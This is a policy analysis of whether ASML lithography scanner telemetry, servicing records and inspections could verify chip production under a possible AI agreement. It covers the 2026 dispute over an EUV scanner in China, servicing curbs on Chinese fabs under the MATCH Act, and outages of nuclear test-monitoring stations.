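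The statements on the record are weaker. Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told a lawmaker two days later that a remote shutdown "can be done", but he was speaking about smart machinery in general. He said the machine would have to be "linked online", and did not say that TSMC's scanners were. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had earlier told CNN that an invasion would leave its factories "non-operable", which would also be true if spare parts stopped arriving. TNW (2024) cited ASML's public statement that its embedded software "steers and controls" all its lithography systems and guessed that a kill switch might be somewhere in the code, but the statement shows only that software runs the scanners.

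Many outlets repeated the story but added little evidence. *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) noted that it was unclear how ASML could disable equipment in a Taiwanese factory. Data Center Dynamics also noted the lack of detail, but went further than Bloomberg by writing that ASML had reportedly installed a kill switch. It also attributed simulations of an invasion to ASML, whereas Bloomberg's sources had attributed them to the Netherlands. In *美媒:阿斯麦向荷兰政府保证,有能力远程瘫痪台积电*, published in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, 倪 and 李 quoted a technology company founder who said that connections for upgrades and diagnosis could also be used for sabotage, and that the industry knew this. He was giving an opinion about equipment in general and offered no evidence about TSMC.

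If the unnamed sources are right that a shutdown is possible, several mechanisms could be behind it, and they need very different connections.

| How the scanner stops | What it needs in advance | What it needs at the time |
|---|---|---|
| ASML sends a stop command | Software that will obey the command | An open network path |
| Hidden code stops it on a set date or condition | An update, over the network or on an engineer's drive | No connection |
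| A lock engages when authorization expires | The lock, and regular renewals | No connection |
| ASML withholds parts and engineers | Nothing | No connection |

A stop command would be the least dependable of these in an invasion. It would have to pass through whatever gateway TSMC maintains between its machines and outside networks, and anyone who controlled the building could unplug the network. ASML would probably have to send the command before soldiers arrived, perhaps with help from TSMC's staff.

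A lock that engages when authorization expires would still work after someone cut the cable. The scanner would run only with a valid authorization, which ASML would renew every few days or weeks. The renewal could come over a gated connection, or an engineer could type a code into a scanner behind an air gap. The lock would work only if the fab could not turn back its clock or remove the check from the software. None of these reports mentions such a lock.

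Choosing how long each permission lasts would be difficult. A captured NXE:3800E with 30 days left on its permission could make up to 158,400 wafer passes, while one with three days left could make at most 15,840. But if TSMC had closed its connections for the roughly three days of the 2018 outbreak, three-day permissions could have expired on scanners the virus never infected, and the lock would have stopped those too. A lock could also stop a fab's production when the vendor or a foreign government caused the lost connection, so a government that depended on the fab would have good reason to object.

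### What is known about TSMC's own connections

In the public account of its security measures, TSMC does not say whether its scanners have a network connection to ASML. It mentions firewalls and network controls, but does not list the data that leave the fab or give rules for when a vendor may connect. The Taipei Times reports that ASML offers joint service contracts under which customers such as TSMC do some of the routine maintenance themselves and can access their own machines' systems. TSMC may therefore need less remote help than a smaller customer would.

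The evidence that a link exists at all is indirect but fairly strong. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* that in 2026 ASML gave officials in Washington a document in which it claimed it could automatically detect any "loss of connectivity" across its EUV fleet. TSMC has bought more of these scanners than any other chipmaker, so the claim could hardly be true unless TSMC's scanners normally had some connection. The 2017 claim that every major foundry used secureWISE also supports this inference. But ASML was answering an accusation, so it too had an interest in making its coverage sound complete.

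Nothing public shows how much data such a link carries, how often, or whether TSMC can close it without asking. Even if Bloomberg's sources are right about a remote shutdown, that would not answer these questions, because an engineer could install the necessary software during a visit. ASML's claim would also be consistent with a connection that sent a heartbeat signal and little else, which would reveal almost nothing about TSMC's process or its customers. A verifier could detect silence over such a link, but to interpret it, the verifier would have to ask ASML or TSMC how often TSMC's scanners lose contact for ordinary reasons.

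## ASML's EUV fleet and the 2026 allegation about China

In April 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met ASML's senior leaders and raised a concern that one of the company's EUV scanners might have reached China. ASML has never had permission to sell one there. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked the first planned sale at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML replied to Lutnick partly by pointing to its network connections, which should make it hard for a scanner to disappear without the company knowing.

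### The allegation and the denial

American politicians already distrusted ASML. In October 2025, a congressional committee on China said that ASML and four other toolmakers had "fueled" Chinese chipmaking (Pietsch, *Applied Materials, ASML Fueled China Chip-making, Lawmakers Say*, 2025). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, urged the Secretary of State in an April 2026 letter to seek curbs on ASML's DUV sales (Bloomberg Government, *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns*, 2026). It isn't clear what prompted Lutnick to ask about EUV that month. American officials had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence (DutchNews, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026).

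After the April meeting, ASML wrote a document titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China" and began circulating it in Washington. Bloomberg obtained a copy and described it in June in an article that Hindustan Times also published, as *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*. According to the document, 314 EUV scanners are operating around the world, 26 have left service, and none are in China. ASML also claims that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity", and that customers cannot move a scanner without its involvement because the handling is so specialized.

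Senior Trump administration officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence for a narrower claim, that ASML had shipped to China components that could be used in EUV machines and specialized equipment for transporting the machines. They refused several requests for proof, saying the information and its sources were too sensitive. They also declined to say whether they had seen evidence of a whole EUV machine in China, or why the government had not taken tougher action if it had such evidence. Silicon Canals describes this as a retreat from the original claim, but none of the officials appears to have withdrawn Lutnick's concern.

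ASML denied both versions of the allegation. It told Reuters on 19 June that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any "component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington later that month to defend his country's export controls. He said on 2 July that his government was not investigating the allegation, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*. By then ASML had asked repeatedly for evidence and received none. People briefed on the claim told The Economist that it was "unverified" yet "not unfounded". That description could fit almost any kind of evidence, from a doubtful informant to an untraced shipping record.

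### The argument from silence

ASML's document, as Bloomberg describes it, lists claims without stating how they connect. Silicon Canals connects them explicitly, arguing that if a machine had gone to China, ASML's monitoring would have flagged the loss of contact.

1. ASML knows of every EUV scanner in existence.
2. It watches every scanner in operation.
3. Anyone who moved one would have to disconnect it or get ASML's help.
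4. No scanner has gone silent without an explanation, and ASML has not helped anyone move one to China.
5. Therefore nobody has moved an operating scanner to China.

The conclusion follows if the claims before it are true, but some of them are much better supported than others. Some of the support comes from ASML's engineers and shipping procedures, not the network.

### Does ASML know and watch every machine?

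The claim to know every machine is credible because ASML is the only maker and the fleet is small. Governments could check part of it. The Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that all equipment explicitly covered by its export rules needs a licence, so its files should show where ASML first sent the scanners it exported, but not whether they stayed there. The Economist's total of 340 machines matches the document's figures (314 plus 26), but it also came from ASML, so it isn't independent confirmation.

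The two categories also don't clearly cover scanners on their way to customers. ASML keeps selling EUV machines, so at most times a few are probably in crates or partly installed. ASML may have counted these as operating, or left them out until they started work. A scanner in crates can't send telemetry, but ASML would still have shipping records and staff waiting at the destination, so it would probably discover a diverted delivery quickly.

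The claim that ASML monitors every operating machine is harder to assess. The Economist reports that ASML monitors its scanners online, but the company could not detect a lost connection to a scanner that a fab had always kept behind an air gap. The document, as reported, does not specify how many of the 314 scanners are continuously connected or what happens when a fab cuts the connection.

ASML can also check on its scanners in person. According to Bloomberg, its employees have to maintain EUV scanners constantly, and The Economist reports that they also handle the components ASML ships to customers' fabs. An engineer who arrives to replace a part will notice if the scanner is gone. A visit is therefore better evidence of a scanner's location than a heartbeat, which shows that something is sending messages but not necessarily where it is. A fab could hide a scanner's absence for a while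 by refusing visits and ordering no parts, but that would look odd because the machine is so expensive to leave idle.

### Could someone move one unnoticed?

Moving a scanner requires unplugging it, which stops it from sending data. The owner could try to hide the move by leaving behind a computer that imitated the scanner. Copying a heartbeat signal would be easy unless the scanner signed each message with a secret key. Faking the detailed data that ASML's engineers use to diagnose faults would be much harder. Even a successful imitation would last only until someone from ASML came to service the machine.

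The machine's size also supports ASML's case. An EUV scanner weighs 180 tons, and ASML ships each one in about 250 crates aboard several Boeing 747s, according to Silicon Canals. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* concludes that nobody could intercept such a shipment without causing an international scandal. That is probably right, but an owner could also take apart a scanner in its own building and send the pieces out over several months through an intermediary.

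Whether a buyer would need ASML's help depends on the buyer's purpose. To print chips, someone would have to reassemble the scanner, align its optics with extreme precision, and keep it supplied with parts. Nobody outside ASML is known to have done this. A buyer who only wanted to study the mirrors or the light source could accept a machine that never ran again. DutchNews wrote that Washington believed a scanner could be operating in China, while Bloomberg wrote only that one might have made its way there. ASML's points about constant upkeep are strong evidence against an operating scanner but weak evidence against a dismantled one in a warehouse.

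The officials' claim about transport equipment matters because, if ASML had shipped such equipment to China, someone there would have had part of what they needed to handle a scanner without the company. Some of the expertise may already be in the country, since Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. But transport equipment would not be proof that a scanner had arrived. It might have had another use, such as moving DUV machines, and nobody can judge that without knowing what the equipment was.

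### The missing record of silences

The argument also depends on ASML having traced the cause of every loss of connectivity, a claim absent from Bloomberg's account of the document. ASML says it can detect such losses, but does not say how many it has detected, how long they lasted, how quickly it noticed them or how it explained them. The phrase "no indication" in the title is a weaker claim than saying that ASML had traced every cause.

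Some of the 314 scanners must lose contact for innocent reasons every year, so the reliability of a bare statement that nothing suspicious had happened would depend on how ASML distinguished suspicious disconnections from ordinary ones. If ASML accepted each fab's explanation without checking it, the evidence would depend entirely on the fabs' honesty.

Most disconnections would be too short for a scanner to have been relocated. If a scanner disconnects on Monday and reconnects from the same site on Thursday, nobody has moved it to China, because no one could take it apart, fly it abroad, bring it back and realign it in three days. To check for relocation, ASML would need to investigate only disconnections that lasted for weeks, and one visit could resolve each of them. The reconnecting machine would have to prove its identity, for example with a digital signature from hardware inside the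 scanner, because otherwise a computer imitating the scanner could reconnect in its place.

A slow alarm would be enough to establish later that a scanner had left the fab, but intercepting the scanner would require a faster alarm, because the crates might cross a border before anyone visited the fab.

How far ASML's assurance should change an official's mind can be put as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability, before ASML replies, that someone has moved a scanner to China. Let *d* be the probability that, if so, ASML would have noticed and admitted it. If ASML would always give a clean report when nothing had moved, the probability after a clean report is:

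P(moved | clean report) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a scanner is missing. If she puts *d*, the chance that ASML would have noticed and admitted this, at 99%, a clean report reduces her estimate to about 0.05%, or one in 1,900. If she puts *d* at 50%, her estimate falls only to about 2.6%. The starting figures are invented, but they show why the quality of the sensors could not settle whether a scanner was missing. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said ASML was not acting in good faith, and someone who believes that will choose a low *d* even if the monitoring works perfectly.

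### Old machines, parts and undeclared production

Even if every claim about the operating scanners is true, the argument does not cover the 26 that have left service, about one in thirteen of those ASML has made. These send no telemetry because nobody is running them. The Economist reports that ASML claims to know where they are too, but it would have to rely on records or visits to know this. The reported figures do not show how many their owners scrapped, stored or stripped for parts. An early EUV scanner might be poor at making modern chips but still be very useful to engineers trying to build their own scanners.

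Remote monitoring is worse at detecting diverted parts than diverted machines. According to The Economist, many industry experts consider it highly unlikely that a whole ASML machine went to China, but some believe that related components could have got there through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Monitoring a complete scanner would not reveal this. If a fab replaced a worn module and sold the old one, the scanner would keep sending normal data. To detect the loss, ASML would have to track serial numbers and require fabs to return old modules.

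The two statements about parts may not conflict. The officials spoke of components that *could be used* in EUV systems, while ASML denied shipping any that were *specially designed* for them. An ordinary pump or circuit board that fitted both DUV and EUV machines would be consistent with both statements, and might not need a licence. Read literally, ASML's phrase "used in an EUV machine" would not cover a frame for transporting one. The company was probably trying to deny the whole allegation, and Bloomberg treated its statement as a denial of the transport claim as well, but the wording could still give a government that already distrusted ASML reason for doubt.

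Tom's Hardware says a scanner has 100,000 components and considers it impossible to build one from spares or scrap. The Shenzhen prototype suggests that a determined team can get further than that, although it had not produced working chips when Reuters reported on it. China's government wants it to do so by 2028, which most industry experts consider unrealistic, according to The Economist. If the American intelligence was about this project, ASML could be right that none of its EUV machines was in China, and Washington could still be right to worry about EUV there. A prototype that ASML never sold would not appear in its fleet count or trigger its alarms.

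A verifier of an AI agreement would also need to detect undeclared production by a scanner that had not moved. Suppose a fab in a country that had agreed to limits closed its gate for a week and ran one scanner at ASML's rated 220 wafers an hour. It could make 36,960 wafer passes, enough for the EUV layers of about 1,850 wafers at 20 exposures each. When the fab reopened the gate, the scanner would report from the same building as before, and ASML could truthfully say that it knew where the machine was and that nobody had moved it. Short disconnections are almost harmless when the concern is relocation, but they matter most for detecting undeclared production, and only the scanner's own records could show what it had done while disconnected.

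### Why the assurance did not settle the dispute

ASML was vouching for itself. Its DUV business in China brought in about a third of its revenue in 2025, according to The Economist, so it had strong reasons to reassure Washington whether or not it had been careless. A sceptical official would therefore want someone else to check the document, though ASML's incentives don't make it false.

It isn't obvious who could independently check where the scanners are. The Dutch foreign ministry approves exports, and it told the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur that approved internal compliance programmes were a safeguard against misuse of exported goods (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025). Exporters run those programmes themselves. Dutch customs can investigate, and Sjoerdsma said prosecutors would step in if it found crimes, but he also called the existing system "incredibly robust" and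 had not asked for an investigation. Dutch customs officers would have no obvious right to enter a fab in Taiwan to see whether a scanner was still there. In a reply to Nieuwsuur about its sales to Chinese chipmakers, ASML said that national security was the responsibility of governments (ASML, 2025).

The American side gave no serial number, date or fab name, which made its claim almost impossible to answer. ASML could not respond by showing that a particular scanner was where it should be. It had to account for every scanner and, as Bloomberg put it, prove a negative. Washington may have had good reasons to protect a source, but it could perhaps have given the Dutch government one checkable detail in confidence. Neither government has said publicly whether that happened.

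Even perfect proof about EUV would have left much of the dispute unresolved, because an accurate count of EUV scanners would not satisfy a government that wanted ASML to sell less to China. The same officials complained to Bloomberg about DUV scanners that ASML had shipped legally before new restrictions took effect, and about ASML's dealings with a Chinese partner of Huawei. TechSpot reported that several European governments opposed the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would further restrict ASML's DUV business. Some of the experts The Economist spoke to thought DUV had been the real issue all along.

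A joint inspection might have settled the narrower question, though a random sample would not be enough. If one of the 340 scanners were missing, inspectors who visited 34 at random would have only a 10% chance of discovering it, and they would have to visit 323 to have a 95% chance. They could shorten the work by using connection records to start with the 26 retired machines and any scanner that had not connected for more than a few weeks. To skip the rest, the Americans would have to trust those records, so ASML would need to let them test how it collects the data and whether someone could fake it.

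## Chinese fabs under servicing restrictions, 2022 to 2026

Chinese fabs make advanced chips on immersion DUV scanners, which ASML's assurance about its EUV scanners did not cover. IO+ writes that more than 300 DUV machines are "thought to be" running in Chinese fabs, but does not say who made the estimate. It probably means immersion machines, because Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimate that China has "several hundred" of those. They also estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024.

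Since 2022 the American and Dutch governments have restricted the servicing of lithography machines in Chinese fabs. Vendors service the machines through on-site engineers, spare parts, software updates and remote telemetry. The first three bring something into the fab, which export controls are meant to prevent. Telemetry sends data out, and export controls don't normally stop a Dutch company from receiving a log file from China. The vendor might stop collecting logs it could no longer act on, but a servicing ban alone would not prove that it had.

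### October 2022: the Americans leave

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued new rules on chipmaking in China. One of them required "US persons" to get a licence before shipping equipment to advanced Chinese fabs or servicing it there, even if the equipment had no American content. The term covered American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. The rules counted a fab as advanced if it made logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below.

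An American engineer at ASML needed a licence to visit one of these fabs, but a Dutch colleague did not. ASML initially went further than the rules required, telling its US staff to stop serving, shipping to or supporting any customer in China while it worked out which fabs the rules covered. This closed the channels only where an American was involved. If an engineer in Arizona had been reading a Shanghai scanner's data, a colleague in the Netherlands could have taken over, and the scanner would have kept sending the same files. A year later the Commerce Department exempted Americans who worked for companies based in allied countries, including the Netherlands.

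American toolmakers could not hand the work to foreign colleagues so easily. Within days of the new rules, the Wall Street Journal reported that KLA and Lam Research had stopped supporting their installed equipment at YMTC, a memory maker in Wuhan, and were withdrawing the staff based there. Parts and software almost certainly stopped too, because the rules also required licences for American goods going to such fabs. It is less certain that the machines stopped sending data to the toolmakers. The toolmakers had little use for logs from machines they couldn't repair, and YMTC had little reason to keep sending them, but that doesn't show that anyone closed the connection.

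### The Dutch licences

In September 2023 the Dutch government began requiring export licences for ASML's newer immersion scanners, and a year later it added two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Fedasiuk and Torres complain that Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stockpile machines. From 2024, ASML could still provide servicing, spare parts and software updates, but only with a Dutch government licence.

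Good evidence indicates that much of the servicing work continued. Fedasiuk and Torres wrote in April 2026 that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML often provides it on site in China. IO+ gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion as the usual estimate of the service revenue ASML would lose if Congress stopped this servicing.

The evidence on parts is more contested. In late 2025 the Dutch programme Nieuwsuur said that parts from ASML had gone to companies in China, including one belonging to CETC, a Chinese state-owned defence group. In *ASML deserved better*, van der Lugt (2025), a China specialist at the Leiden Asia Center, objected that the programme had not established what the parts were or which systems they were for. Even if Nieuwsuur was right about the deliveries, the parts might have been ordinary ones for old machines.

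According to the American Enterprise Institute, a US rule of December 2024 also limited licences for software that could unlock DUV scanners for multi-patterning. An ordinary bug fix would presumably not fall under that rule, though it might still need a Dutch licence. EU export law treats sending controlled software over a network as an export, so the restrictions on updates also cover those delivered remotely. They do not apply to a scanner sending a wafer count back to ASML, so the same connection could be closed to updates but still carry logs out.

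### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses of the US Congress on 2 April 2026. Under the original House bill, American officials would have pressed allies to require licenses for servicing at certain Chinese fabs and to apply a "policy of denial" to applications. The fabs included every site run by the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, and Huawei, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office. Allied governments would have had 150 days to comply before the United States could extend its own controls to their companies.

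Later that month Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gave allies 240 days, with one possible extension of 60, and treated the channels differently:

- **Engineers on site** would need a licence to work at a covered fab.
- **Spare parts** would face a presumption of denial, which means officials would normally refuse the licence. The text covers foreign-made parts with any controlled American content at all, so an engineer might get permission to visit and have nothing to install.
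- **Software updates** count as servicing and would need a licence. But software is also something a company exports, so an update might face the presumption of denial as well.
- **Remote data** is only partly covered. The definition of servicing includes remote work and "diagnosing", so ASML would need a licence to use a scanner's logs to find a fault. The definition does not mention merely receiving data.

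A cautious company might disconnect the machines rather than argue in court that receiving a heartbeat signal isn't servicing. Congress could remove the legal doubt with one sentence exempting the passive receipt of data.

It is also unclear how much easier a servicing licence would be to get than a parts licence. A later clause would require officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the clause just before it concerns the presumption of denial for exports. If "the same standard" refers to that presumption, most of the concession on servicing would disappear.

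The text exempts existing fabs in China owned by companies based elsewhere, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, so scanners there could remain connected and serviced. Servicing immersion scanners in Chinese-owned fabs would generally require a licence, even if those fabs made only older chips.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Under a late concession she described, toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. The April replacement had already moved in that direction, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* had reported a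 softening earlier in the year. The negotiators had not released the defence bill, so it was unclear whether the final version went further. If the measure became law on 31 December and kept the 240 days, allies would have until late August 2027.

The Dutch government rejected the compromise. Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma still wanted to stop the bill and would consider how to oppose its application if it passed. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and that EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should agree on controls, not have them imposed.

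The table separates closures that a rule or report documents from those that are only probable.

| Step | Engineers on site | Spare parts | Software updates | Remote data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rules, October 2022 | Documented: US persons need a licence | Documented: licence for US persons and US goods | Documented: licence for US persons and US goods | Inferred: US persons stop remote support; machines may keep sending |
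| ASML's instruction, October 2022 | Documented: US staff stop | Documented: US staff stop shipping | Inferred: US staff stop | Inferred: other staff can still read data |
| Withdrawal from YMTC, October 2022 | Documented: KLA and Lam staff leave | Inferred: closed | Inferred: closed | Inferred: perhaps closed |
| Dutch licensing from 2024 | Documented: work continues under licence | Documented: licence needed | Documented: licence needed | Inferred: open if the fab allows it |
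| MATCH Act, April replacement (not law) | Documented: licence needed | Documented: presumption of denial | Documented: licence, perhaps with presumption of denial | Documented for remote diagnosis; unclear for receiving data |

### Do the scanners still report to ASML?

These measures do not establish whether a particular scanner at SMIC, YMTC, CXMT or a fab linked to Huawei still sends data to ASML. ASML's claim that it could detect any loss of connectivity covered only EUV scanners. The coverage figures for secureWISE are worldwide totals, and Gerhardt's list of supported equipment shows only that an immersion scanner in Shanghai could use the system.

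The closest documented case of export rules affecting connections is PDF Solutions' refusal of some renewals, but those renewals might have been for its data-analysis software, not secureWISE.

Servicing offers indirect evidence of whether a fab's machines are connected. If ASML engineers still visit a fab twice a year, it probably has some arrangement for giving them logs, though the engineers may read the logs at the machine or carry them out on a drive. A fab without official support may have no such arrangement. Connectivity therefore probably varies a great deal between Chinese fabs, and a verifier could not assume that the 300 machines were all connected or all disconnected.

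Chinese law could also cut off a connection. Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and its implementing rules, a company must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. Rules issued in March 2024 eased this by letting companies treat data as unimportant unless the authorities have designated it otherwise. A fab might therefore be free to send routine machine logs to ASML today but lose that freedom if a regulator designated them important. Scanners across the country could then stop sending logs in the same week, and the verifier would see an outage with a common cause unrelated to what any fab was producing.

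The same law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty inspectorate might not count as such a body, but a fab's lawyers would want written confirmation of that. Any agreement that relied on telemetry from China would need Beijing to approve the transfers in advance and promise not to withdraw that approval while the agreement lasted.

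### The "eyes and ears" claim

Chinese fabs may also suspect that their data will reach the American government. In November 2025 two Bloomberg journalists published *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld*, a Dutch book about the struggle over ASML's machines (Baazil and Koc, 2025). It attracted attention for the claim that ASML had offered to be the American government's "eyes and ears" in China.

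ASML rejected the claim on 20 November in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025). It called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "factually incorrect" and "significantly misleading". The company said it had warned the authors in writing before publication that the book contained highly inaccurate statements, and it denied ever knowingly breaking an agreement with the Dutch or American government.

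The authors say they spoke to more than a hundred people on background and based every important revelation on several sources with direct knowledge. Readers can't check these accounts because they don't know who the sources are. ASML had a strong reason to deny the claim whether or not it was true, because it could lose its Chinese customers if they believed it. Even if the offer was made, it need not have involved telemetry, since engineers who visit fabs and salespeople who take orders also learn a great deal about a customer's plans.

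For a security manager at SMIC, even a modest chance that the claim is true may justify disconnecting a machine, because the fab can often get it repaired during a visit but can't take back a log that has reached a foreign government. The same book repeats the claim that ASML could stop a scanner remotely, this time attributing it to what ASML employees told Dutch officials. A fab that believed this would have a reason to disconnect even if it had nothing to hide. ASML's efforts in 2026 to reassure Washington about its EUV fleet may have made Chinese customers more nervous, although answering an accusation about its own exports isn't spying.

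The MATCH Act would give fabs a more concrete reason to hide their data. Under the April replacement, American officials would review every year which Chinese facilities make advanced chips, and those facilities would lose access to parts. A scanner's logs can reveal advanced production, because repeated, very precisely aligned exposures of the same layer are a sign of multi-patterning. A fab that shared the logs most useful to a verifier could therefore lose its supply of parts. A fab that made only older chips might want to share its logs to prove it, but the bill would cover some companies' fabs whatever they made, so those companies would gain little by sharing.

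A disconnected lithography machine is weaker evidence of a violation in a Chinese fab than in an Arizona fab, because the Chinese fab has several credible reasons to disconnect that have nothing to do with breaking an agreement. A Chinese fab that was violating the agreement could also use those reasons as an excuse.

### Would a ban reduce China's output?

Supporters of a servicing ban expect the existing machines to wear out. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that has endorsed the MATCH Act, argues that ending servicing could make Huawei's fleet obsolete within a few years. American Enterprise Institute researchers Fedasiuk and Torres are more cautious. They warn that the fleet could run indefinitely if servicing continues, and could undermine every other restriction.

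Without new parts and expert adjustment, a scanner breaks down more often and aligns its exposures less accurately. Multi-patterning is especially sensitive to misalignment because its separate exposures have to fit together within a few nanometres. Servicing restrictions would therefore probably hurt advanced production before ordinary production, which is what their supporters want.

How much it would suffer depends partly on how many scanners Huawei needs. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Huawei aims for 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that go into its AI chips, in 2026. If each wafer has room for 60 dies and only 20% work, the low yield they cite for SMIC's more difficult 5-nanometre process, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers. They describe a 7-nanometre chip as having more than 80 lithography steps, with the dozen or so most critical layers exposed up to four times.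 That gives about 116 scanner passes per wafer if immersion scanners do every exposure, or roughly 15.5 million passes a year.

Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical maximum for one machine at 2.4 million passes a year. At half that speed, about 13 of the fleet's more than 300 scanners could do the work. The assumption about dies per wafer is invented, and most of the fleet is presumably busy with other chips. Still, the result suggests that a ban would have to disable nearly the whole fleet before a shortage of scanners alone stopped production on this scale. Until then, the owners could keep the best machines running with parts from the others.

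Critics argue that a ban would speed up China's efforts to do without ASML. According to IO+, they think Chinese companies could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they already have. Fedasiuk and Torres write that Chinese engineers have reportedly built their own tools to get around the restrictions on software for multi-patterning. The critics also expect retaliation, perhaps through tighter controls on raw materials. Complying with a ban could also expose ASML to heavy penalties in China under decrees adopted in 2026, which apply to foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

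Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, answers that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry whatever the West does. If he is right, continued servicing does little to restrain Beijing. But a fab that can still get reliable help from ASML has less need to risk its production on a new Chinese supplier, and a servicing ban would end that help.

YMTC evidently stayed in business after American toolmakers withdrew their support in October 2022, since Baumgartner's office still considered it important enough in 2026 to name among the companies that needed tighter restrictions. This is only partial evidence of what a scanner ban would do, because KLA and Lam make inspection and etching equipment, not scanners, and YMTC may have obtained help elsewhere.

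### What a verifier would lose

A servicing ban would also make an agreement harder to verify, even if it reduced China's output as much as its supporters hope. If ASML maintained 300 scanners every six months, its engineers would make about 600 visits a year. On each visit, an outsider to the fab could see that the machine was still there, whether anyone had modified it, and how many wafers its counter had recorded. Orders for parts would roughly indicate how heavily a fab used its machines, and telemetry could cover the time between visits. An agreement would still have to authorise ASML to share this information with a verifier, but ASML would collect far less of it after a ban.

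A ban would also undermine the idea of using silence as an alarm. A verifier can express the strength of the evidence as a ratio:

P(silence | violation) / P(silence | no violation)

Suppose that connected scanners go silent for at least a day in 50% of months when their fab is violating the agreement and in 5% of months when it is not. The ratio is 10, so observing such a silence multiplies the verifier's odds of a violation by 10. If a ban leads every scanner to disconnect permanently, both probabilities become 100%, the ratio falls to 1, and silence no longer changes the verifier's estimate.

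Licensing would preserve some of this evidence, but the quality of that evidence would depend on officials in Washington and The Hague. If they approved a repair at one fab and refused the same repair at another, a verifier might receive data from the first and none from the second even if both fabs were doing the same thing, so the verifier would need a current list of the licences granted, refused and expired. Governments could also make preserving the wafer counter a condition of each repair, though a Chinese fab would be more likely to accept this if the records went to a neutral body rather than the American government.

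A future agreement could also use servicing as an incentive, promising fabs parts and expert help for as long as a scanner stayed connected and its records matched the fab's declarations. That offer would lose value as fabs learned to repair their own machines. The MATCH replacement would expire after five years, and by then some fabs might no longer need ASML.

Reconnecting the scanners would not recover the missing records. During those years a fab might have replaced a scanner's control computer, rewritten its software or moved parts between machines. ASML's engineers would have to inspect each scanner before anyone could trust its counter again, and production during the gap would be hard to reconstruct. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem after Iran withdrew monitoring.

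Supporters of a ban can reply that there is no agreement with China to verify, and there may never be one. It might seem unwise to give up a chance to slow Chinese chip production now in order to monitor it under a hypothetical treaty. That argument is strongest if the machines fail quickly. If a few dozen can run for many years on salvaged parts, the ban would leave much of the advanced production in place and remove the outsiders best placed to notice it.

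## Nuclear monitors that stopped reporting: Russia in 2019 and Iran from 2021

Nobody has yet had to decide what it means when a lithography scanner stops reporting under an AI agreement, but nuclear monitoring bodies have dealt with governments whose data stopped arriving. In August 2019, several Russian stations that test the air for radioactive particles stopped sending data after an explosion, and Russian officials blamed network problems. In February 2021, Iran announced that it would withhold recordings from inspectors' cameras, and the following year it had many of the cameras removed. The loss of Iranian data did far more lasting damage to what the monitors knew, although the Russian outage looked more suspicious.

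### The stations downwind of Nyonoksa

On the morning of 8 August 2019, an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, a village on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute, an American research centre, concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile (Webb 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*).

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions. Some detect the blast through the ground, the air or the sea. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* reports that one seismic station and three stations that detect very low-frequency sound recorded the Nyonoksa explosion. To learn whether a blast was nuclear, the CTBTO relies on radionuclide stations,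 which pump air through a filter for one day, let the filter sit for a second and measure its radioactivity for a third. Russia had seven radionuclide stations, and only two were still sending data by 13 August.

Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried any radioactive plume. The table lists the simulation's dates beside those of the outages.

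| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of plume | Status on 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | No resumption announced |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | No resumption announced |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | No resumption announced |
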